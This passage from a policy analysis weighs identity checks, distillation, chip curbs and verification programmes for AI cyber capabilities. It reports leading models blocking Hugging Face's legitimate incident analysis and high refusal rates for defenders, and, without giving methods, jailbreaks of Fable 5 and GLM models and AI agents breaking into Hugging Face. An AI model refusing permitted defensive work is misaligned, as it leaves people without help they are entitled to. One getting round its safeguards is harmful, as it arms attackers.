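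China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short interval between American releases and Chinese ones. That is a reasonable argument that Chinese developers didn't copy the newest American model, but they could still have copied the one before it.

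The timing also raises doubts about Kratsios's claim. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days and came back only two weeks before Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher for K3 (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). Moonshot could have distilled Fable, as Kratsios says, and still have gained very little from it.

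Anthropic can count exchanges on its own servers, so its totals are measurements, although SCSP stresses that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic had to infer who was behind the accounts, however. It says data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and pointed to particular researchers at DeepSeek. That is fairly strong evidence if Anthropic has described it accurately. But the number of exchanges can't show how much a model improved as a result.

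### How much distillation helps

Dario Amodei wrote for Anthropic in July 2026 that distillation cannot make Chinese models equal to American ones but can bring them "to within a few months". This is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, but that finding doesn't show how large the lag would be without distillation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this question.

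Epoch's newsletter gives a best guess that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. Part of the evidence comes from Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so the newsletter treats this saving as an upper limit for distillation. It calls the evidence patchy, and a saving in computing does not translate directly into months.

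Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important. It helps most early in post-training, when a model learns by imitating good answers. Developers then rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and this stage now accounts for more of the final performance. He adds that the most capable model is often not the best teacher. Developers can also train on the outputs of open-weight models, which require no account. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). As open-weight models improve, identity checks on Claude or GPT will therefore do less to keep good training data from open-weight developers.

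Lambert also says that distillers need the closed model's reasoning as well as its final answers, and that they get it by working around the API's intended behaviour. If so, hiding the reasoning better may do more to limit distillation than identity checks.

The companies' defences show signs of working. Z.ai planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports, without giving a source, an internal estimate by DeepSeek researchers that their lag could grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if they lost all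 access to distillation. Neither report separates the effect of identity checks from that of other defences, such as software that spots suspicious patterns of requests.

Others disagree about whether the US can stop distillation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) single out distillation, among the ways Chinese developers benefit from American technology, as one that plausibly matters a lot and is relatively easy to fix. Uren (2026) is much more pessimistic in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The size of the Alibaba campaign supports Uren's view, but the delay to GLM-5.5 is evidence for tilmanr and Schaeffer's.

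### If the lag grew from five months to seven

If identity checks lengthened open-weight models' lag behind closed models from five months to seven, an ability that closed models gained in January would reach open-weight models in August instead of June. Each new ability would stay exclusive to closed models for 40% longer.

The earlier formula gives a rough value for those months. In the worked example, a check averted 336 units of harm per hundred misusers while the open-weight model was weaker, and 112 once the two models were equal. If a hundred people try to misuse the new ability each month, keeping the open-weight model weaker for two more months averts an additional 448 units. An identity check that few misusers would notice could therefore still be useful if it slowed the open-weight model's developers.

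This assumes that open-weight developers fall two months further behind once and then keep pace. If losing distillation made them permanently slower, the lag would keep growing. Developers who made ten months of progress each year would go from five months behind to seven after one year and nine after two. If they found substitutes for the lost data, the lag might return to five months.

Identity checks alone would probably add less than two months. If the reported DeepSeek estimate is right, a complete loss of distillation would add three to six months. To add two months, checks would have to achieve between a third and two-thirds of that effect, even though proxies, cloud resellers and open-weight teachers would remain. A few weeks is a more defensible guess, and the true figure could be close to zero.

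A better estimate would need at least three kinds of evidence:

- Researchers could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the training data include a closed model's answers. Comparing the copies on private benchmarks would show how much ability distillation adds.
- AI companies could stagger the introduction of checks, as in the displacement study suggested earlier, and measure suspected distillation across all accounts and at rival companies, in case the traffic had merely moved.
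- Testers could compare the lag in skills that distillers target, such as coding and tool use, with the lag in other skills. If checks work through distillation, the lag should grow more in the targeted ones.

A longer lag in Chinese models helps against misuse only if their developers would have published the weights. Epoch's newsletter points out that Alibaba releases most of its models openly but keeps its best ones closed. Stopping Alibaba from improving a closed model might protect Anthropic's business without changing which models people can download and misuse.

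### Customers who leave

Identity checks could shorten the lag if they sent enough honest customers to open-weight models. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. The developer whom OpenAI locked out after verification turned to competitors but may have chosen another closed model. No published count shows how many people have left over verification or where they went.

American companies have reasons besides identity checks to use open-weight models. Fortune reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a Kimi model to help build its Composer 2 agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives simpler work to Kimi K2.6. Kimi K3 costs 70% less than Fable per output token, so a company may well switch to save money even if it has never faced an identity check.

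Identity checks would probably bring open-weight developers little extra money. Moonshot's financial adviser said in May that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was more than $200 million, and the company had just raised $2 billion from investors. If verification drove away customers who spend $20 million a year, and all of them went to Moonshot, its revenue would rise by about 10%, but the increase would equal only 1% of what it had raised. Much of that spending would actually go to other companies that host Moonshot's Kimi models, or to rival closed models.

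Customers who move to open-weight models also report faults, write guides, adapt their software and give hosts a reason to offer more models. This probably improves the models' ease of use more than their capabilities. In the formula, it would therefore raise s, the share of blocked misusers who switch, more than O, the harm they can do afterwards.

### The June 2026 shutdown

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, in or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, which was a much larger disruption than an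 identity check. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic's statement that day, as summarised by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, said the government was worried about a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards on some security tasks, such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

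The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that exporting the models no longer required a licence. Anthropic confirmed this the same day in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

This was an export restriction, not an identity check, but it gave customers, especially foreign ones, a good reason to prefer weights they had already downloaded, which no government order can switch off. It also showed that identity checks can protect some honest users, because Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had known its users' citizenship. An ordinary check would not have been enough, since a driving licence generally doesn't prove citizenship. Foreign customers would have lost access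 whatever the check.

The shutdown could help researchers estimate how many customers leave when access becomes harder. GLM-5.2 also came out in June, so a general rise in the use of open-weight models that month would be weak evidence that the shutdown drove customers away. Researchers could instead check whether Fable customers moved more work to open-weight models than customers who had used only older Claude models. If even a sudden shutdown permanently moved few Fable customers, a request for a passport would probably move fewer.

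### Chip supply

The number of chips a developer can use probably affects the lag more than identity checks do. Epoch's newsletter reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If distillation cuts the computing a developer needs severalfold, it makes up for only part of that difference. Amodei calls restricting chips the most efficient and direct way to stop authoritarian governments from building more powerful models than the US has.

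Chinese developers had been getting round the restrictions by renting advanced chips in other companies' data centres abroad. In May, US guidance from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, confirmed that exporters need licences to supply such chips to companies headquartered in China, even for use elsewhere, but those companies could still rent them. According to The News International, a new rule has required licences since 19 November for renting computing power equivalent to roughly 750 Nvidia H100s or more. A misuser needs far less than that to run an existing model, so the rule can slow the development of new models but does not affect those already available.

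Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. Suppose each new Moonshot model is two months behind the best closed model at release. With releases every six months, the lag grows to eight months before the next model arrives and averages five. Releasing every twelve months would raise the maximum lag to fourteen months and the average to eight.

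That is an average increase of three months, compared with perhaps a few weeks from identity checks. The increase could be larger if the new models were also weaker when they came out. The effect on misusers would be smaller if other open-weight developers released good models in between, as Z.ai did in November with GLM-5.4. That model has 750 billion parameters, a quarter of the number planned for GLM-5.5, but Z.ai says a new design lets it match models of about GLM-5.5's planned size.

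Chip restrictions may also make identity checks more valuable. A developer with few chips has more to gain from copying a rival's work, so blocking the copying hurts it more. The two effects will be hard to separate, both because they interact and because OpenAI's approval rule for resellers took effect on 20 November 2026, the day after the chip rule did. If open-weight models fall further behind in 2027, comparing the lag before and after that week won't show which rule was responsible.

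## Three worked estimates and where to place a check

This section applies the formula for the harm a check averts to three kinds of misuse: scam text, exploits built from published software fixes, and unaided intrusion into a hardened network. Each estimate assumes 100 people (N) would each do 10 units of harm with the closed model (C), or 1,000 units in total without a check. A unit of fraud and a unit of network intrusion represent different amounts of damage, so the results show only the share of each kind of harm that a check averts.

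In the estimates for scams and published fixes, the check is an ordinary request for an identity document, and the account has the usual safeguards. In the estimate for the hardened network, the check is the approval a company requires before it relaxes those safeguards. Every value below is a judgement because nobody has measured these quantities directly, though evidence narrows some of the ranges.

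| Input | Scam text | Exploits from published fixes | Hardened network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who get past the check (e) | 0.3–0.7 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.1–0.4 |
| Share of those stopped who switch (s) | 0.5–0.9 | 0.8–0.95 | 0.8–1 |
| Harm with an open-weight model (O) | 9–10 | 8–12 | 2–6 |
| Harm with neither model (Z) | 4–8 | 1–3 | 0–4 |

### Reasons for the values

Scammers need only an adequate model, so O is close to C. The lower value of O, 9, allows for the possibility that a closed model is better at keeping a wary victim talking. An established gang with its own scripts could do most of its harm without any model, so Z goes up to 8. Z is 4 for a scammer who can't write the victim's language. Perhaps half the scammers who know only a chat app would switch to an open model, compared with nine in ten of those who already automate their messages. The evasion rate of 0.3 comes from the original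 example, and 0.7 allows for a busy trade in stolen and resold accounts.

For published fixes, the open-weight model may be the better tool. GLM-5.3 successfully attacked six Firefox releases without refusing, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol on an ordinary account completed only 1.5% of a set of advanced hacking requests, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). O is therefore 12 if the closed model's safeguards hold. It is 8 if attackers can pass the work off as security testing and so use a stronger model, which might succeed against Chrome, where GLM-5.3 failed.

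Z is low because building these exploits used to take rare skills. Anthropic notes that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after the fix for the flaw it used, and that 16 of 25 flaws in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant took a month or more to exploit. A value of 3 describes someone who already has some of those skills. Most people the check stopped would probably switch. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to ignore its restrictions. The lower value of s, 0.8, allows for people who don't want to rebuild their tools. The range for e reflects the proxies and stolen keys found in recent hacking campaigns.

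O could be as low as 2, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the hardened network and GLM-5.3 is worse than Sol at building exploits. The higher value, 6, allows for the possibility that an open-weight model might break into many real networks, since many are easier to break into than AISI's simulation. It also allows for targets that neither model can break into, where restricting access to the closed model prevents nothing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

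A lone amateur could do nothing to such a network without a model (Z = 0), but a state-backed team could do a fair amount (Z = 4). The team would certainly switch, but one amateur in five might give up. Evasion is less likely here because the company asks for much more than a passport. The criminal who tried more than a dozen ways into an unreleased Claude model failed each time, which supports a value near 0.1. The value of 0.4 allows for front companies, dishonest employees and hijacked accounts.

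### Results

The lower rows of the table change one input across its range while the others stay at their midpoints.

| Harm averted, out of 1,000 units | Scam text | Exploits from published fixes | Hardened network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest result | 6 | −78 | 240 |
| All inputs at their midpoints | 78 | 35 | 465 |
| Highest result | 245 | 170 | 756 |
| Changing only e | 47 to 109 | 20 to 50 | 372 to 558 |
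| Changing only s | 43 to 113 | 14 to 56 | 450 to 480 |
| Changing only O | 60 to 95 | −26 to 96 | 330 to 600 |
| Changing only Z | 48 to 108 | 31 to 39 | 450 to 480 |

The estimate for scams depends most on the share of scammers who switch to open-weight models, though evasion of the check and what scammers can do without AI matter almost as much. With all inputs at their midpoints, more than three-quarters of the harm averted comes from people who give up instead of switching. If nine in ten switched, the total harm averted would fall from 78 units to 43.

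For published fixes, O matters most and determines whether the check does any good. The lowest result, −78, comes from the check that is hardest to evade. When the open-weight model is the more harmful tool, a check that stops more people sends more of them to that model.

For the hardened network, O again matters most, followed by evasion, but the check prevents at least 24% of the harm in every combination. This is the only one of the three estimates in which preventing harm is a strong reason for a check.

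That estimate assumes that OpenAI would relax its safeguards for everybody if it had no approval process. It would more likely keep them on for everybody. Compared with that policy, approving some customers averts no harm and adds some, because a few misusers will get through. Suppose misusers without approval do 4 units of harm each with an open-weight model. If 25 of the 100 obtain approval and do 10 units each instead, the programme adds 150 units. OpenAI accepts this risk so that defenders can do work the ordinary model refuses, and the programme is worth having only if that work is worth more than the added harm.

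### What honest users lose

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service has 100,000 honest customers and 100 scammers. Its check wrongly refuses or deters 2% of the honest customers, who lose $100 each. The other 98,000 each lose five minutes, worth $2.50, which brings the total cost to $445,000. At the midpoint, the check prevents as much harm as about eight scammers would do, so it pays for itself only if an average scammer does at least $57,000 of damage with the model. For exploits built from published fixes, the break-even figure is about $127,000 per attacker. A single check covers both groups and also helps with tracing, so a company should add up these benefits before comparing them with the cost.

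An approval programme for advanced hacking tools affects far fewer people. If 2,000 honest organisations each spend $500 on an application, and 200 wrongly refused ones each lose $5,000 of work, the programme costs them $2 million in total, or about $43,000 to prevent as much harm as one intruder would cause. One successful intrusion into a well-defended company could easily cost more than that.

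Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many honest applicants it turns away, but some of their rules make mistakes hard to correct. In August, OpenAI did not allow retries or appeals after a failed verification for its security programme, and its support staff could not explain the result. The company admitted that it had removed some individuals' access after its own technical error, and told them that reapplying would not guarantee that they got it back. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

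### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber early in 2026 so that its models would refuse vetted security workers less often. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes an April expansion that gave more powerful tools to people who passed stricter verification. At the time, Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI has since made the programme part of Daybreak, its range of security products, with two levels of access.

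Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals aged 18 or over and organisations can apply. Daybreak Red is for authorised security assessments and advanced research into software flaws, and only organisations can apply. OpenAI requires further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for this work.

Red access unlocks far more than Blue. OpenAI tested how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Blue and 1.5% without it. Blue removes the filters around the model but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into it. This is OpenAI's own test, and it measures willingness more than skill. Still, it suggests that a criminal who got Blue access by fraud would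 gain little for the most dangerous work, so a careful check matters more for Red.

OpenAI also monitors approved users and makes them accept legal terms. Since 1 September, it has required individuals to sign in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful. OpenAI does not let approved users resell their access or build it into products for customers. Approval does not include zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no copy of prompts and answers.

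### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme had a single level of access until October 2026. The version Anthropic published on 6 October has three tiers, all of which include Claude Mythos models:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
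| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity or business, describe their work and accept the terms. Red Team Access also requires evidence of competence. A security firm can qualify if it has a recognised testing accreditation or was recently credited with discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and proof of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

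Anthropic may refuse organisations whose identity it can't confirm, that a government might compel to hand over access, or that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Checking a passport isn't enough to make these judgements, because they are about what might happen to the tool later.

Some activities stay forbidden in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
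- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

Anthropic keeps participants' data so that it can look for misuse. But organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally with zero retention. This exception weakens tracing, though probably for customers Anthropic already knows well.

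The security rules may matter as much as the identity check, because they reduce e in a way that asking for another document can't. API keys for Defense Access expire within seven days, and from 15 December the tier will not allow them. A seven-day limit would have forced the ShinyHunters criminals, who used one stolen key for about three weeks, to steal at least two more.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

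In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The company wanted to use AI to reconstruct the break-in, which meant giving a model large amounts of real attack code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that commercial providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The blocked requests went to Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026), and the agents behind the break-in ran on OpenAI models.

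Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own equipment before an attack. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open weights, but it says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many other defenders were also meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. An approval programme is meant to solve this, and Anthropic's Defense tier now covers the kind of work Hugging Face was doing. But the attack unfolded over a weekend, so a two-day review would have helped only if Hugging Face had applied beforehand. Self-hosting also kept stolen passwords and attack data inside the company, which isn't possible under a programme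 that requires data retention.

The closed model's value to a defender, as to an attacker, is what it adds beyond the best open-weight alternative. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the logs, so access to Claude would have added little there except convenience. A closed model could add much more when a defender is looking for unknown flaws in software that open-weight models can't break. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws in the kernel (the central program) of a popular operating system, all of which could let an attacker gain extra privileges. A verification programme that enables work like this may be worth running even if it stops hardly any attackers.

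### Checking only what open-weight models lack

A company can leave most uses of a model open and ask for verification only where the model can do something harmful that open-weight models can't. OpenAI's programme partly works this way, giving Blue users reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol but requiring Red for GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI keeps moving older models to the easier level as open-weight ones catch up, the strict check will stay limited to models near the frontier.

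Another option is to verify users when a safeguard blocks their legitimate work. Anyone can use Claude to review code or repair known flaws, and Anthropic suggests applying to its programme if Claude blocks something more advanced. Most programmers then never have to show an identity document. The weakness is that when the filter blocks harmless work by mistake, the people doing that work have to go through the check.

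A company can also deliver results without giving customers access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The customer can't instruct Mythos to write an exploit. A list of flaws could still help someone who uploaded another organisation's code, so the host has to consider who owns the code as well as who owns the account. Many hospitals and small firms want repairs and have no use for an exploit, so the scanner would be better for them than having to pass a demanding check.

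### When to review a check

A check that prevents harm in January may prevent almost none by August. Companies could therefore adopt a rule that when an open-weight model matches the ability a check protects, they must reassess whether the check still prevents any harm or only helps trace people. This would take four steps.

1. When it introduces the check, the company names the ability it protects, chooses a test of that ability, and decides how close a score counts as a match.
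2. When a strong open-weight model comes out, a government institute or another outside tester runs it on that test within a month, with its refusals removed and a good harness.
3. If the scores match, the company recalculates the harm averted, comparing the open-weight model with the closed one as customers actually get it.
4. If little prevention remains, the company drops the check, moves it to a newer ability, or says publicly that it is keeping the check for tracing or some other purpose.

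A month is realistic. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after its release.

The company should fix the margin before it sees the scores, because otherwise it could choose whichever margin gives the answer it prefers. Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as comparable to Mythos Preview, but on one test GLM-5.3 built only 89% as many working exploits. A company that required 85% would review its check, while one that required 90% could leave it unchanged.

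An open-weight model that matches a closed model on one ability shouldn't end the checks on other abilities. GLM-5.3's exploits would be a reason to review a check on exploit building at the level of Mythos Preview, but not a check on GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to break into a hardened network. The rule also shouldn't apply to refusals and filters, because one careless release could then give every other company a reason to remove them.

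Several signs suggest that a check has outlived its purpose, even before a formal review:

- The company can't name a harmful ability that its model has and open-weight models lack.
- Most of the misusers it catches had already passed the check or were using someone else's account.
- Investigators keep finding open-weight models doing the same job in real attacks.
- The company says the check is for tracing, but it deletes the logs too soon or can't point to a case in which a verified name helped.
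- Honest specialists prefer a weaker open-weight model because approval is too slow or too uncertain.

None of these is conclusive alone. For instance, a company would also catch mostly verified misusers if the check had scared off all the others.

### Policy responses

Governments and companies have at least four options. They can drop broad identity checks, limit them to frontier models, extend them to companies that host open-weight models, or test all sufficiently capable models before release.

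Dropping broad checks fits the low estimates for scams and published fixes, and it would spare many honest people the trouble of verifying their identity. The main drawback is that it would be harder to link a banned person's accounts and to slow distillation. A company that values those benefits could still justify a broad check, but only on those grounds.

Confining checks to frontier models puts them where they prevent the most misuse, but it also gives a few companies the power to decide who gets the best defensive tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, which had reached more than 200 companies and governments by June. Published criteria, quick decisions and an independent appeal would reduce that problem, but OpenAI refused appeals in August.

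Extending checks to hosts of open-weight models would make the easiest alternative harder to use. If every large host verified its customers and watched for misuse, both s and O would fall. But misusers could still go to a host in a country without the rule, or rent hardware and run the weights themselves. The rule would also burden cheap services whose honest customers often chose them for privacy. It makes most sense for the few open-weight models with dangerous abilities, and only if hosts in several countries adopt it.

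Testing before release is the only one of the four that could stop a dangerous ability from reaching the public in downloadable form. It became part of a wider argument in July 2026, when reports suggested that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall them and modified copies are hard to trace. It opposes prohibition, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', that outsiders can examine an open model and repair its weaknesses, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

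Dario Amodei replied within days, in a statement published by Anthropic, that the company had never advocated a ban. He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would not affect criminals, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses. Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted mandatory testing to settle such questions, with exemptions for less capable models from start-ups and universities, and said the testing would have to be global and include China.

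Experts on open models disagree on this point. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates models, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly. The three estimates can't settle this because they include only the harm attackers do. Hugging Face's experience supports Delangue's claim for organisations with skilled staff and their own servers, which most hospitals don't have.

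In August, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, attacked the idea of an AI regulator. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reports Sacks's argument that an agency like the one that licenses American drivers would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the US against China, which would not adopt the same limits. Sacks also accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the largest companies and exempt smaller ones. Kahn mostly sides with Amodei, pointing out that restaurants and carmakers still compete under safety rules, though he concedes that big companies find such rules easier to meet.

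Sacks's worry about queues is reasonable, and a deadline for the tester would partly address it. His point about China is harder to answer, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and a purely American test would not stop their release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so at least one Chinese developer accepts a short delay. Z.ai then published a model whose safeguards Fasano and colleagues could bypass most of the time. A test prevents misuse only if somebody can stop the release when the result is bad. The White House's voluntary framework does not provide that power, and The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open models.
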